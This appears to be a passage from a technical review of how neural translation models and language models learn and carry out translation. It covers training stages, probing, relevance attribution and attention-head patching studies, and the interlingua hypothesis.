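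The measures can disagree, because only the second reflects how far words move. Swapping neighbouring words throughout a six-word sentence (2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5) gives 0 on the first measure and 0.2 on the second, while moving the second half to the front (4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3) gives 0.8 and 0.6. In the experiments, the two measures gave similar results.

### Frequent words first, complex word order last

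For the first 500 training steps, every token in the translations was one of the ten most frequent in the target language. *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT* (Voita, 2021) illustrates this with the sentence *six months of construction works, that's brutal*. The model first repeated the most common German token, then a common pair and a common three-token sequence, and then strung frequent phrases together. Words related to the source appeared only after that.

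During this stage the fluency scores rose well above those of human translations. These scores are higher for common word sequences, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the output reads well. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the score was higher for word pairs than for five-word sequences, so the model was producing common pairs that did not yet form fluent longer phrases. The researchers' name for the stage, "target-side language modelling", describes it better than "fluency".

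Next, the model learned to use the source, and quality rose quickly. BLEU was already good after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. At the start of the last stage, translations tended to follow the source almost word by word, which seems to have caused some omissions. For example, the phrase *axis configuration* has no Russian translation in the same order, and an early checkpoint's translation left out *configuration*.

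In the second half of training, from step 40,000 to step 80,000, BLEU improved by only 0.4 points and token accuracy did not noticeably change, even for rare words. But the word order of the translations kept moving away from that of the source. The fuzzy reordering score changed about half as much as in the preceding stage.

Voita and colleagues interpret this last stage as the model slowly learning the natural word order of the target language. Human translations reorder more than machine translations, so the change is in the right direction, though some of the new orders may be no better than the old ones. Fast_align also makes mistakes, and if it makes more of them on freer translations, part of the measured change could be alignment noise.

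Two other designs, a decoder-only Transformer and an older recurrent network, went through the same stages. On English–German, they had BLEU scores of 26.8 and 24.0, compared with 28.2 for the original Transformer. The decoder-only model's score was closer to the original Transformer's than to the recurrent network's, but its word order was nearly as simple as the recurrent network's. The researchers suggest that an encoder, which reads the source in both directions, makes complex reordering easier to learn. Most language models are also decoder-only, but the result may not apply to them because this model was small and trained only on translation data.

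The sequence partly agrees with He and colleagues' finding that simple phrases enter the phrase table first. In both studies, translations in source order come before reordered ones.

However, the target-side stage has no counterpart in the phrase table and could add false entries to it. A model that produces *die* and *und* regardless of the source will often be right in forced decoding because these words are common. The earliest tables from He and colleagues could therefore list *the–die* and *and–und* as learned translations before the model had started to use the source.

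### A change that BLEU barely registers

The late changes in word order are a further problem for validating a summary of a model by its correlation with BLEU, as He and colleagues did with their phrase tables. A summary that follows BLEU's early rise can have a high correlation even if it contains nothing about word order. One that recorded the late changes could even have a lower correlation, because it would keep changing after BLEU had levelled off.

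BLEU compares sequences of several words, so it can detect changes in word order. But *Die Kommission hat gestern den Vorschlag angenommen* and *Gestern hat die Kommission den Vorschlag angenommen* are both correct German translations of the same English sentence. A model that switches from the first to the second gains points only when the reference has the second. Across a test set, such gains and losses can largely cancel out. A better validation would therefore check a summary against separate measures of word choice, word order and fluency.

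Voita and colleagues also found a practical use for the simpler translations of earlier checkpoints. Some translation models, called non-autoregressive models, produce all the words of a sentence at once. They cannot adjust each word to the words before it, so they learn better from simple, regular translations. Developers usually train them on the output of a conventional model, called the teacher, instead of on human translations.

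The teacher is usually fully trained, which in this experiment meant 200,000 steps. Using its checkpoint from 40,000 steps instead improved the non-autoregressive English–German model by 1.1 BLEU points. The two checkpoints had similar BLEU scores, so they differed in a way BLEU did not reflect. The earlier checkpoint's simpler word order is a likely reason for the improvement, although the checkpoints may also have differed in other ways, such as their choice of rare words.

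### Averaging the share of the source

The three stages match an earlier result from inside the network. In their companion study of source and target contributions, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the model's top token and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit *j* divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units *i* that feed into it, in proportion to their positive inputs $z^+_{ij}$ (constant terms left out):

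$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\,\frac{z^{+}_{ij}}{\sum_k z^{+}_{kj}}$$

The total stays the same at every step, so after rescaling, the shares of all source and prefix tokens add up to one. The researchers then averaged the total share of the source at each target position *t* over *N* = 1,000 sentence pairs:

$$\bar R_t(\text{source}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i R^{(n)}_t(x_i)$$

This global claim comes from averaging per-example scores, which is legitimate here for several reasons. The relevance for each prediction always totals one and is split between the same two groups, source and prefix. A share of 0.7 therefore means the same in every sentence, and no sentence counts for more because its raw scores are larger. Every sentence also provides evidence about both groups, as it does about every attention head but not about every word.

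All sentence pairs in an evaluation set also have the same length, for example 20 source and 23 target tokens. This matters because the share of the source drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token, and with mixed lengths, position 23 would be the end of some translations and the middle of others. The researchers found the same patterns at other lengths.

The average describes the typical balance for sentences of this kind, but the balance for a particular word can differ. An average of 0.6 could mean a share of 0.6 in every sentence, or 0.9 in half of them and 0.3 in the other half.

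Averaging also cannot remove a bias in the scores. Suppose a unit receives an input of 3 from the prefix, 1 from one source word and −2 from another. Counting only positive inputs gives the source a share of 0.25. The method also allows equal weighting of the source's shares of the positive and negative inputs (0.25 and 1), which gives 0.625. The researchers chose the positive-only version because the alternative did not produce reasonable patterns in maps of the scores. They made this choice by judging how plausible the scores looked, without testing whether they were faithful to the model.

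*Neural Machine Translation Inside Out* explains that changes in the shares matter more than their absolute size. Comparing two versions of a model cancels a bias that affects both equally, but not one that grows or shrinks during training.

One such comparison used prefixes taken from unrelated sentences. The share of the source fell sharply even when the prefix was only one token long, as it did in the hallucinations that Ferrando and colleagues provoked. The researchers then compared training methods. Ordinary training, like forced decoding, shows the model only correct prefixes. Minimum risk training, which scores the model's own whole translations, led to the highest source share after an unrelated prefix. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share, while doing the same to the source words lowered it.

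During ordinary training, the source share first fell, then rose, and then changed very little. When Voita and colleagues repeated the measurement on English–German and English–Russian, these phases matched the stages they saw in the translations. The share fell while the model was producing frequent phrases and rose while quality was improving. This agreement supports the averaged scores, because an early translation can be seen to ignore its source without any attribution method. But the share was almost constant in the last stage, so, like BLEU, it misses most of the change in word order.

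### Grammar before translation in a language model

A language model can learn to translate without being trained to. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary text in nine languages, half of it English. They added no parallel text, although the data contained a little by accident. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, for a total of 200.

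In the translation test, the model had to translate a word after seeing five word pairs as examples. The test covered 100 concepts and 72 language directions. The grammar test, mostly on subject-verb agreement, measured whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model was right more than 90% of the time in each of six European languages.

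At that point the model was still poor at translation. Its most common mistake was to copy the source word or a word from the examples, and at the peak such copies made up 56.3% of its answers. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word. When asked for the French for *irrtümlich* (mistaken), it produced *irréparable*, which starts with the same letters but means something else. After about 11 billion tokens of training, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying then declined. By the end of training, its average accuracy was 32.1% and still rising.

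Like the NMT models, the language model acquired knowledge of the target language before it learned to translate. This similarity is not very surprising, because the language model was trained to predict ordinary text, which does little to reward translation directly. The test also uses single words, so it cannot show whether the language model learns complex word order last, as the NMT models do.

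Körner and colleagues found that translations can lag behind what the network has learned. When they combined the middle layers of a half-trained checkpoint with the other layers of the final model, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. A checkpoint's translations therefore show when an ability becomes usable, which may be well after parts of the network have acquired it.

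### Reading grammar from the layers

Probing tests whether a model's internal vectors contain grammatical information that its output may not show. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a grammatical property from these vectors. If the probe can predict from the vector for *Vorschlag* that the word is the object of the sentence, the vector contains that information.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, applied this method to recurrent NMT models with two to four layers. They trained each model, froze it, and ran it on sentences with grammatical labels. They then trained a logistic regression to predict each word's label from that word's vector alone, and tested it on other sentences. For relations between words, the logistic regression received the vectors of two words already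 known to be related and predicted only the type of relation.

The table compares some of the results with a baseline that always chooses the most frequent label for a word or pair of words. Morphological tags record features such as case, number and tense, and this dataset has 509 of them for German.

| Property | Language | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | German | 94.0% | 88.4% |
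| Morphological tag | German | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| Morphological tag | Czech | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Syntactic role of a word | English | 91.9% | 72.1% |
| Syntactic relation between two words | German | 91.5% | 69.0% |
| Semantic relation between two words | English | 81.5% | 57.3% |

The baseline is weak on words missing from the probe's training data, about 10% in the German test of syntactic relations. Many of these words may occur in the NMT model's much larger training corpus, so part of the gap could come from vocabulary rather than grammar.

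Comparisons between networks avoid this problem. In a network with random weights, the vectors became much less informative after the first layer. The probe identified about 80% of English syntactic relations from the fourth layer of a network trained only to reproduce English sentences, compared with 88% for networks trained to translate. The copying network reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6 in one test, so copying well did not require better grammatical information.

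Morphological tags were easiest to read from the first layer, while syntactic and semantic relations were usually easiest to read from the third or fourth. The higher layers helped most with words that are far apart. As the distance between words grew, accuracy fell by as much as 25% in the lower layers but by less than 5% at the top.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can find information that does not affect the model's predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately, without involving the original task.

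In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the objection on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of these models, compared with 82.9% in a model trained on the same amount of mixed data.

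Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% for both kinds of training data, which is still above chance. In an artificial task, the probe could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to the answer. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy cannot show which information a model relies on. They consider probes useful for finding what information a set of vectors offers to a later system.

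The comparison with the copying network partly answers this objection. The network that learned to translate gained syntactic information that the copying network did not, which suggests that syntax is useful for translation. But copying requires very little knowledge of context, and a network trained on another task that requires more might have gained the same information as a by-product.

Other replies concern the probe itself. A powerful probe may learn the labels of individual words instead of reading them from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and defined selectivity as

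$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Linear probes, such as the logistic regression of Belinkov and colleagues, tend to score well on this measure. Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's effort as the length of the shortest code that transmits the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Belinkov cites a study in which models tended to use properties that were easy to extract by this measure. Ease of extraction is therefore better evidence of use than accuracy alone, but the link is still a correlation.

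*Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) shows how far information and behaviour can differ. It examines how three NMT models translate English passives into Chinese. The usual Chinese passive, marked by *bei*, mostly describes unpleasant events, so it is a poor choice for *I was praised by my teacher*. The researchers fine-tuned the models on sentence pairs that demonstrate this and compared the models' choices with those of human translators.

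| Model | *Bei* expected: before → after | Active voice expected: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 75.4% → 81.5% | 10.2% → 25.4% |
| NLLB-600M | 69.2% → 78.5% | 35.6% → 59.3% |
| mBART50 | 81.5% → 84.6% | 35.6% → 50.8% |

Both columns improved, so the models did not simply become less likely to use *bei*. Ma and colleagues also trained probes to predict from each layer whether the Chinese sentence should be active or passive. In NLLB-600M, fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of the encoder probes and raised that of the decoder probes by about 4.5 points on average. This is much smaller than the 23.7-point gain in active translations, and because the probes were tested on only 45 sentences, it amounts to about two sentences per layer.

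One explanation is that NLLB-600M already had much of the necessary information and fine-tuning taught it to use that information. The probes cannot confirm this, because they would give the same result if the model based its choice on something else that tends to occur with unpleasant events. Amnesic probing, which *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) describes, tests this more directly by removing the information from the vectors and checking whether the model's performance changes. If NLLB-600M then went back to using *bei* for praise, that would be evidence that it had been using the information.

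## Intervening on the parts of language models that translate

Amnesic probing intervenes on a model, and researchers now run similar tests on individual components of language models, mostly attention heads. They change what a head contributes, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure the effect on the translation. If the translation changes, the model was using the head for that input, which a probe or an attention map cannot show.

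### Copying a head's output from one run into another

The standard technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, records a component's activity in one run and copies it into the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, use pairs like this one, in which 中文 means "Chinese":

| Prompt | Text | Expected next token |
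|---|---|---|
| Translation | English: "cloud" - 中文: " | 云 (cloud) |
| Counterfactual | English: "cloud" - Nothing: " | none in particular |

Suppose the model gives 云 a logit (its score before the softmax) of 20 after the translation prompt. The researcher runs the counterfactual prompt and records one head's output at the last position. They then run the translation prompt again, replacing that head's output with the recorded one. If the logit of 云 falls to 19, the head's effect is −5% (the figures are invented). Repeating this for every head and averaging over many words shows which heads matter. Zhang and colleagues use a variant called path patching, which also holds the other heads at their original outputs, so the result excludes changes in how later heads respond.

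The procedure resembles prediction difference, but it replaces a component's output instead of an input word. The replacement comes from a real prompt, so it is less artificial than a row of zeros. But the choice of counterfactual limits what the test can find. Both prompts contain *cloud*, so a head that handles the word identically in both gets a score of zero, however much the model's output depends on that head.

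Exact patching also takes a separate run for every component and every example. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing all of them on 5,600 examples would take about 5.7 million runs. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, therefore use a gradient approximation called attribution patching:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h - h') \cdot \nabla M(h)$$

Here *h* is a head's output for the original prompt, *h′* is its output for the counterfactual, and *M* measures how strongly the model prefers the correct translation. Two forward passes give the differences for all the heads, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. If the gradient is (2, 1) and the difference is (0.3, −0.1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This is gradient times embedding applied to head outputs instead of embeddings, with the counterfactual in place of the all-zero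 input. It assumes that *M* changes at a constant rate between the two outputs.

### Heads for translating single words

Zhang and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on single words in English, Chinese, German, Russian and French. Their lists have 115 to 139 words per language, mostly single-token nouns, and they kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the right token's logit by more than 1%. These heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 and in the last two layers. Translation directions that share a source or target language had more than 60% of their key heads in common. Opposite directions, such as Chinese–English and English–Chinese, shared more than 70%.

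The researchers sorted the key heads by what they attend to from the end of the prompt. Source heads attend to the word that needs translating. Indicator heads attend to the names of the languages and to punctuation such as the colon, which signal that a translation should follow. Positional heads attend mainly to neighbouring tokens. The interventions show that these heads matter, but the researchers assigned the roles from attention patterns alone.

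To check the ranking, the team replaced the outputs of key heads with their averages over counterfactual prompts, starting with the most important head. English–Chinese accuracy fell sharply, but it changed by at most about 2% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads.

They also tried training only the key heads. Updating 64 of them raised the Chinese–English BLEU score from 15.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.4 for training the whole model, and preserved the model's score on a general knowledge test. This suggests that the ranking is useful, but training randomly chosen parameters also helped. On German–English, training key heads raised BLEU from 24.8 to 37.1, while training an equal number of random parameters raised it to 32.5, so about 63% of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

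### Separate heads for language and meaning

A sentence takes many tokens, so researchers have to decide where in the translation to measure an effect. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) choose the position where two prompts lead to the most different predictions. They give the model the reference translation up to that point, as in forced decoding. They tested models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 families in 20 directions, between English and ten other languages ranging from French to Wolof.

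Their normal prompt has five example translations and a new source sentence, with no instruction and no language names. They corrupt the examples in two ways. To isolate the choice of target language, they replace each translation with a correct one in some other language. To isolate meaning, they keep the target language but pair each source sentence with an unrelated one. They then copy activity from the normal prompt into the corrupted one, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues do, and measure how much of the correct prediction returns:

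$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde c,\ a^{(l)}(\tilde c) \leftarrow \bar a^{(l)}(c)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde c)$$

The normal prompt is *c*, the corrupted prompt is $\tilde c$, *y* is the correct next token and $a^{(l)}$ is the output of head *l*. If patching a head raises the probability of *y* from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's score is log 4, or about 1.4. The bar marks an average over many normal prompts, so the patch contains what those prompts have in common and very little that is specific to any one sentence.

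Only 5 to 10 heads stood out in each case, less than 1% of the total. The heads for language and the heads for meaning were mostly different. For the top 5% of each ranking, the researchers report an overlap of 0.13 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), so about 23% of the heads in one set were also in the other. Two random sets would share about 5%.

The team then gave the models a source sentence with no examples and no mention of translation, and steered them by adding the average outputs of the selected heads at every step of generation. Steering about 1% of the heads for language and 1% of those for meaning produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Steering only one kind gave much worse results.

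Removing heads affected translation from English and into English differently. When Gemma-3-12B translated from English, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix several languages in a single sentence. Removing meaning heads made its output worsen more gradually, as it translated poorly and repeated the source. In translations into English, the model kept writing English whichever heads the researchers removed, and the meaning heads mattered more. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by English, which makes English the default. Removing random heads did much less damage.

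The steering results support a broader claim than an average patching score would, because they show that the same intervention works on new sentences. Lasnier and colleagues found the heads with one set of sentences and steered the models on 1,012 others. They also found the heads using prompts made only of examples, then removed those heads under a prompt with an explicit instruction, so the heads matter under at least two prompt formats.

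The meaning vectors also transfer between directions. A vector from one language pair worked about as well as the vector from another, except in directions involving Wolof, which the models translate badly. The language vectors depend on the target language. The tokens closest to the English–French language vector included *French*, *à* and *Québec*, and those closest to the English–Swahili one included *Tanzania* and *Kenya*. The tokens closest to the meaning vectors were a mix from many languages.

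All 20 directions include English, however, so these experiments cannot show whether the same heads handle translation from Hindi to Japanese.

The results from single words and whole sentences agree only in part. When Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to English–Chinese in Llama-2-7B, four of the top five heads from Zhang and colleagues' single-word study were language heads. This makes sense because replacing 中文 with *Nothing* removes the target language but keeps the source word. But the most important head in the single-word study had almost no effect in Lasnier and colleagues' test. A head's importance therefore depends on the counterfactual, the task and the model.

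### Translation as reading and writing

Brinton and colleagues propose that a language model has little machinery specific to particular language pairs. Their interlingua hypothesis is that the model turns the source sentence into features that don't belong to any one language, then writes the target sentence from those features. It would also use these features when working in a single language. They test this in three ways, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B.

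If the hypothesis is right, a model's ability in each of two languages should predict how well it translates between them. The researchers fitted this formula to BLEU scores for 18 languages:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}(S, T) \approx b_0 + b_1 m_S + b_2 m_T + b_3 m_S m_T$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the model's scores on a test in the source language *S* and the target language *T*, and the fitted numbers $b_0$ to $b_3$ are the same for all language pairs. The researchers added the interaction term $m_S m_T$ to see whether BLEU depends on the combination of the two scores. The table shows R-squared, the share of the variation in BLEU that the formula accounts for.

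| Test in each language | Llama, no interaction | Llama, with interaction | Aya, no interaction | Aya, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Grammar | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Perplexity | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The interaction term adds almost nothing, but it can detect only one kind of dependence on the language pair. Suppose a model is especially good at Spanish–Portuguese because it was trained on many parallel texts in those languages. If its Italian is as good as its Portuguese, the product is the same for Spanish–Italian and Spanish–Portuguese, so the formula cannot predict better translation for Spanish–Portuguese.

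In a second, more convincing analysis, Brinton and colleagues predicted each BLEU score from one number for the source language and one for the target language, each based on that language's average BLEU scores. These predictions accounted for 93% of the variation in scores for Llama and 88% for Aya, so at most 7% and 12% could be specific to the language pair.

These results are still correlations. More training text in a language would probably improve both the knowledge score and the translations, regardless of how the model translates. The low figures for perplexity also fit the hypothesis poorly, since perplexity is the most direct measure of how well a model predicts a language. They may be low partly because perplexity per token is hard to compare across languages that the model splits into tokens differently.

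### The same heads in 56 directions

For causal evidence, Brinton and colleagues applied attribution patching to all 56 directions between eight languages, with 100 sentence pairs per direction. The two prompts contain the same two example translations but different source sentences. The measure compares the probability of the correct translation *r* under each:

$$M = \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{orig}}) - \log \pi(r \mid p_{\text{cf}})$$

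The prompt $p_{\text{orig}}$ contains the sentence that *r* translates, and $p_{\text{cf}}$ contains an unrelated one. A head that only makes the output more fluent should have little effect on *M*, because fluency doesn't depend on whether the prompt contains the right source sentence.

One of the three controls used a copy of the source sentence as the "translation". In the other two, neither source sentence matched the output; the source and output were in different languages in one control and in the same language in the other. The average effect of the top ten heads was 5.2 times as large in real translation as in the mismatched cross-language control for Llama, and 4.3 times as large for Aya. The leading heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and layers 15 to 20 of Aya. The most widely shared heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions, and each nearly always pushed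 the same way, either for or against the correct translation.

This is good evidence that the models use the same components for many language pairs, but weaker evidence that they use the same features, since one head can carry different information for different languages. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested a model on working out which of two people receives something. The model reused components across four languages, but the signals those components passed on were often language-specific.

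Patching one translation into another gives more direct support for shared features. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), researchers copied activity from a German–Italian prompt about one concept into a French–Chinese prompt about another, using 200 pairs of prompts. If the model then produces the Chinese word for the concept in the German prompt, the copied activity contains that concept in a form that isn't specific to Italian. They conclude that the models represent concepts independently of language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. The shared form may still be biased towards one language. Zhang and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B translated the German or Russian word for *book* into Chinese, its middle layers produced vectors closer to the English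 word than to the words in other languages.

Another part of the interlingua hypothesis is that models use their translation machinery for tasks in one language. To test this, Brinton and colleagues took the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and replaced each head's output with its average. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they did this to random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right answers to knowledge questions from wrong ones, and the drop was larger than with random heads.

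The grammar test gave a less clear result. It measures how much higher a probability a model assigns to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one, and the table shows the average change in this margin across eight languages.

| Heads removed | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that most favour correct translations | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that most oppose correct translations | +0.179 | +0.072 |
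| Random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the helpful heads did about as much damage as removing random ones. The researchers point out that the margin fell in all eight languages, but removing random heads also lowered it in seven of the eight, in both models. The opposing heads provide better evidence, since removing them improved the margin in every language and removing their random counterparts had no such effect. These heads clearly affect both tasks, but they might do so by making the model less confident in its predictions, which would not require shared features of meaning.

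### Learning to translate from text in one language

The third test uses Xhosa, a South African language that the models translate poorly. If translation consists of reading and writing, training on ordinary Xhosa text should improve translation almost as much as training on translations. Brinton and colleagues trained one copy of each model on 100 million tokens that were 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no aligned sentences. They trained another copy on Xhosa–English sentence pairs. They used TinyAya-3B here in place of the larger Aya model.

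| Direction and model | Before | After ordinary text | After sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa–English, Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa–English, TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English–Xhosa, Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English–Xhosa, TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

From Xhosa into English, ordinary text produced 99% of the improvement for Llama and 73% for TinyAya. This is strong evidence that, once a model can translate between other languages, it doesn't need parallel text to become much better at translating from a new one. From English into Xhosa, ordinary text produced only 38% of Llama's improvement but slightly more than all of TinyAya's. The scores into Xhosa are so low that they are weak evidence of how a competent model would translate.

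Some of the gain may be unrelated to Xhosa. When the researchers trained Llama mainly on ordinary German text instead, its Xhosa–English score also rose, from 16.84 to 19.13. Training on Thai did not change the score. The evaluation prompts also contained example translations, which gave the models some help in recognising the task.

The experiment is also compatible with other mechanisms. A model with separate machinery for Xhosa and English could benefit from reading Xhosa better if it had already learned the basics of that machinery. Brinton and colleagues accept that other mechanisms probably exist alongside the shared one, and make no claim about what a model needs during its original training.

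### What an average over sentences supports

Each attribution-patching score comes from gradients at one sentence, so it is a per-example attribution to heads instead of words. The claim about 56 directions is based on an average of these scores. Averaging is reasonable here, as in the study by Maka and colleagues, because every sentence adds evidence about every head.

The accuracy of the single scores is a concern. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a patch $\delta$ as

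$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where *a* is the component's original activity. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The term with *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the slope changes along the way, and $\Phi$ is what remains. On three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Brinton and colleagues used, the average error for the five most important components was between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects. None of the tasks was translation.

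Such errors can change a ranking. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons that attribution patching misses components. Attention can already be so concentrated that its gradient is close to zero, and positive and negative effects can cancel. An early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found an R-squared of only 0.27 between exact and approximate scores.

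Patching a shortlist of components exactly would correct a consistent underestimate, which adding more sentences would not. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so a few exact runs can remove much of the error. Brinton and colleagues would need about 56,000 patched runs to test ten heads exactly on all 5,600 sentence pairs. Their removal experiments already show that the selected heads matter, but the ranking may still have missed other important heads.

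Even exact effects vary from one input to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and with the gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean.

If a head's scores had a standard deviation equal to their mean, an average over 100 sentences would have a standard error of 10% of the mean, accurate enough to identify the leading heads. But if the scores were also normally distributed, the head would have the opposite effect in 16% of sentences. The average would therefore be reliable for the 100 sentences as a group but a poor guide to the head's effect in any one of them.

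Averages also hide components that matter only occasionally. Suppose a head raises the log-probability of the correct translation by 5, but only in sentences about court proceedings, which make up one sentence in 200. Its average effect would be 0.025, compared with about 1.08 for the leading head in Llama. It would look irrelevant, although without it the model might get legal terms wrong. Reporting the spread of each head's scores, or its largest effects, would reveal such heads.

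The wording of the prompt may matter too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that when GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, the sentence templates fall into two groups, and the important connections for one group have almost no overlap with those for the other. An average over both groups would describe a mechanism that the model never uses as a whole. The paper also shows that some extreme differences between samples arise instead because a common quality score divides by a number close to zero.

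Brinton and colleagues patched only the last token before the translation, so their map leaves out anything heads do at earlier positions. They also used only one prompt layout. Repeating the measurement with several layouts, and grouping the sentences by topic and structure before averaging, would show how much the map depends on the layout and the kind of sentence.

### Where translation happens and which translations a model knows

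Even a complete map of the important heads would not be a lexicon, because both studies start from known correct translations and produce a list of components. Zhang and colleagues chose the words in advance and kept only those that the model translated correctly. Brinton and colleagues supplied the correct translation of every sentence.

Lasnier and colleagues add the same steering vectors to the model whatever the source sentence is, so the vectors cannot contain the translation of a particular word. They cause the model to translate, and the rest of the network has to supply *proposal* for *Vorschlag*. Similarly, a model that can translate *bank* only as *Bank* and one that can also translate it as *Ufer* could have the same language heads and meaning heads.

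Important heads may not store any translations. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that a component's importance during a run doesn't show that its own parameters implement the ability, since it may be passing on the results of earlier components. In the single-word study, some of the largest effects came from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. Patching the last feed-forward layer changed the correct token's logit by as much as 70%. A search for stored word translations should therefore include these layers and change their parameters as well as their outputs.

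### What a phrase table would describe

If language models translate through shared features, a German–English phrase table describes their behaviour but not their mechanism. No part of the model would link *Vorschlag* directly to *proposal*. One step would lead from *Vorschlag* to some features, and another from those features to *proposal*. Ignoring context, the probability in the table would be

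$$P(t \mid s) = \sum_{f} P(f \mid s)\,P(t \mid f)$$

where *s* is the source word, *t* the target word and *f* a feature. A description of the mechanism would list the two probabilities on the right separately. For the eight languages in the patching experiment, that would mean eight lists for reading and eight for writing, instead of 56 phrase tables.

Models with different features can produce the same phrase table, so the table alone cannot show what the features are. Suppose it translates *Vorschlag* as *proposal* 70% of the time and *suggestion* 30% of the time. One model might have a single feature for *Vorschlag* and select the English word during generation. Another might have separate features for formal proposals and casual suggestions, each with its own English word. Their German–English tables would be identical, but their German–French tables could differ, because only the second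 model distinguishes the two meanings before generating French. Comparing phrase tables across several target languages could therefore provide some evidence about the mechanism.

Researchers could also test the hypothesis by changing a single entry. They could train a model to translate *Vorschlag* as *motion*, using only German–English examples, and then check its translations in other directions. If the training changed how the model processes German, its German–French translations should shift. If it changed how the model produces English, its French–English translations should shift. If neither shifted, the change would be specific to the German–English pair, and the new row in the phrase table would come close to describing part of the mechanism.
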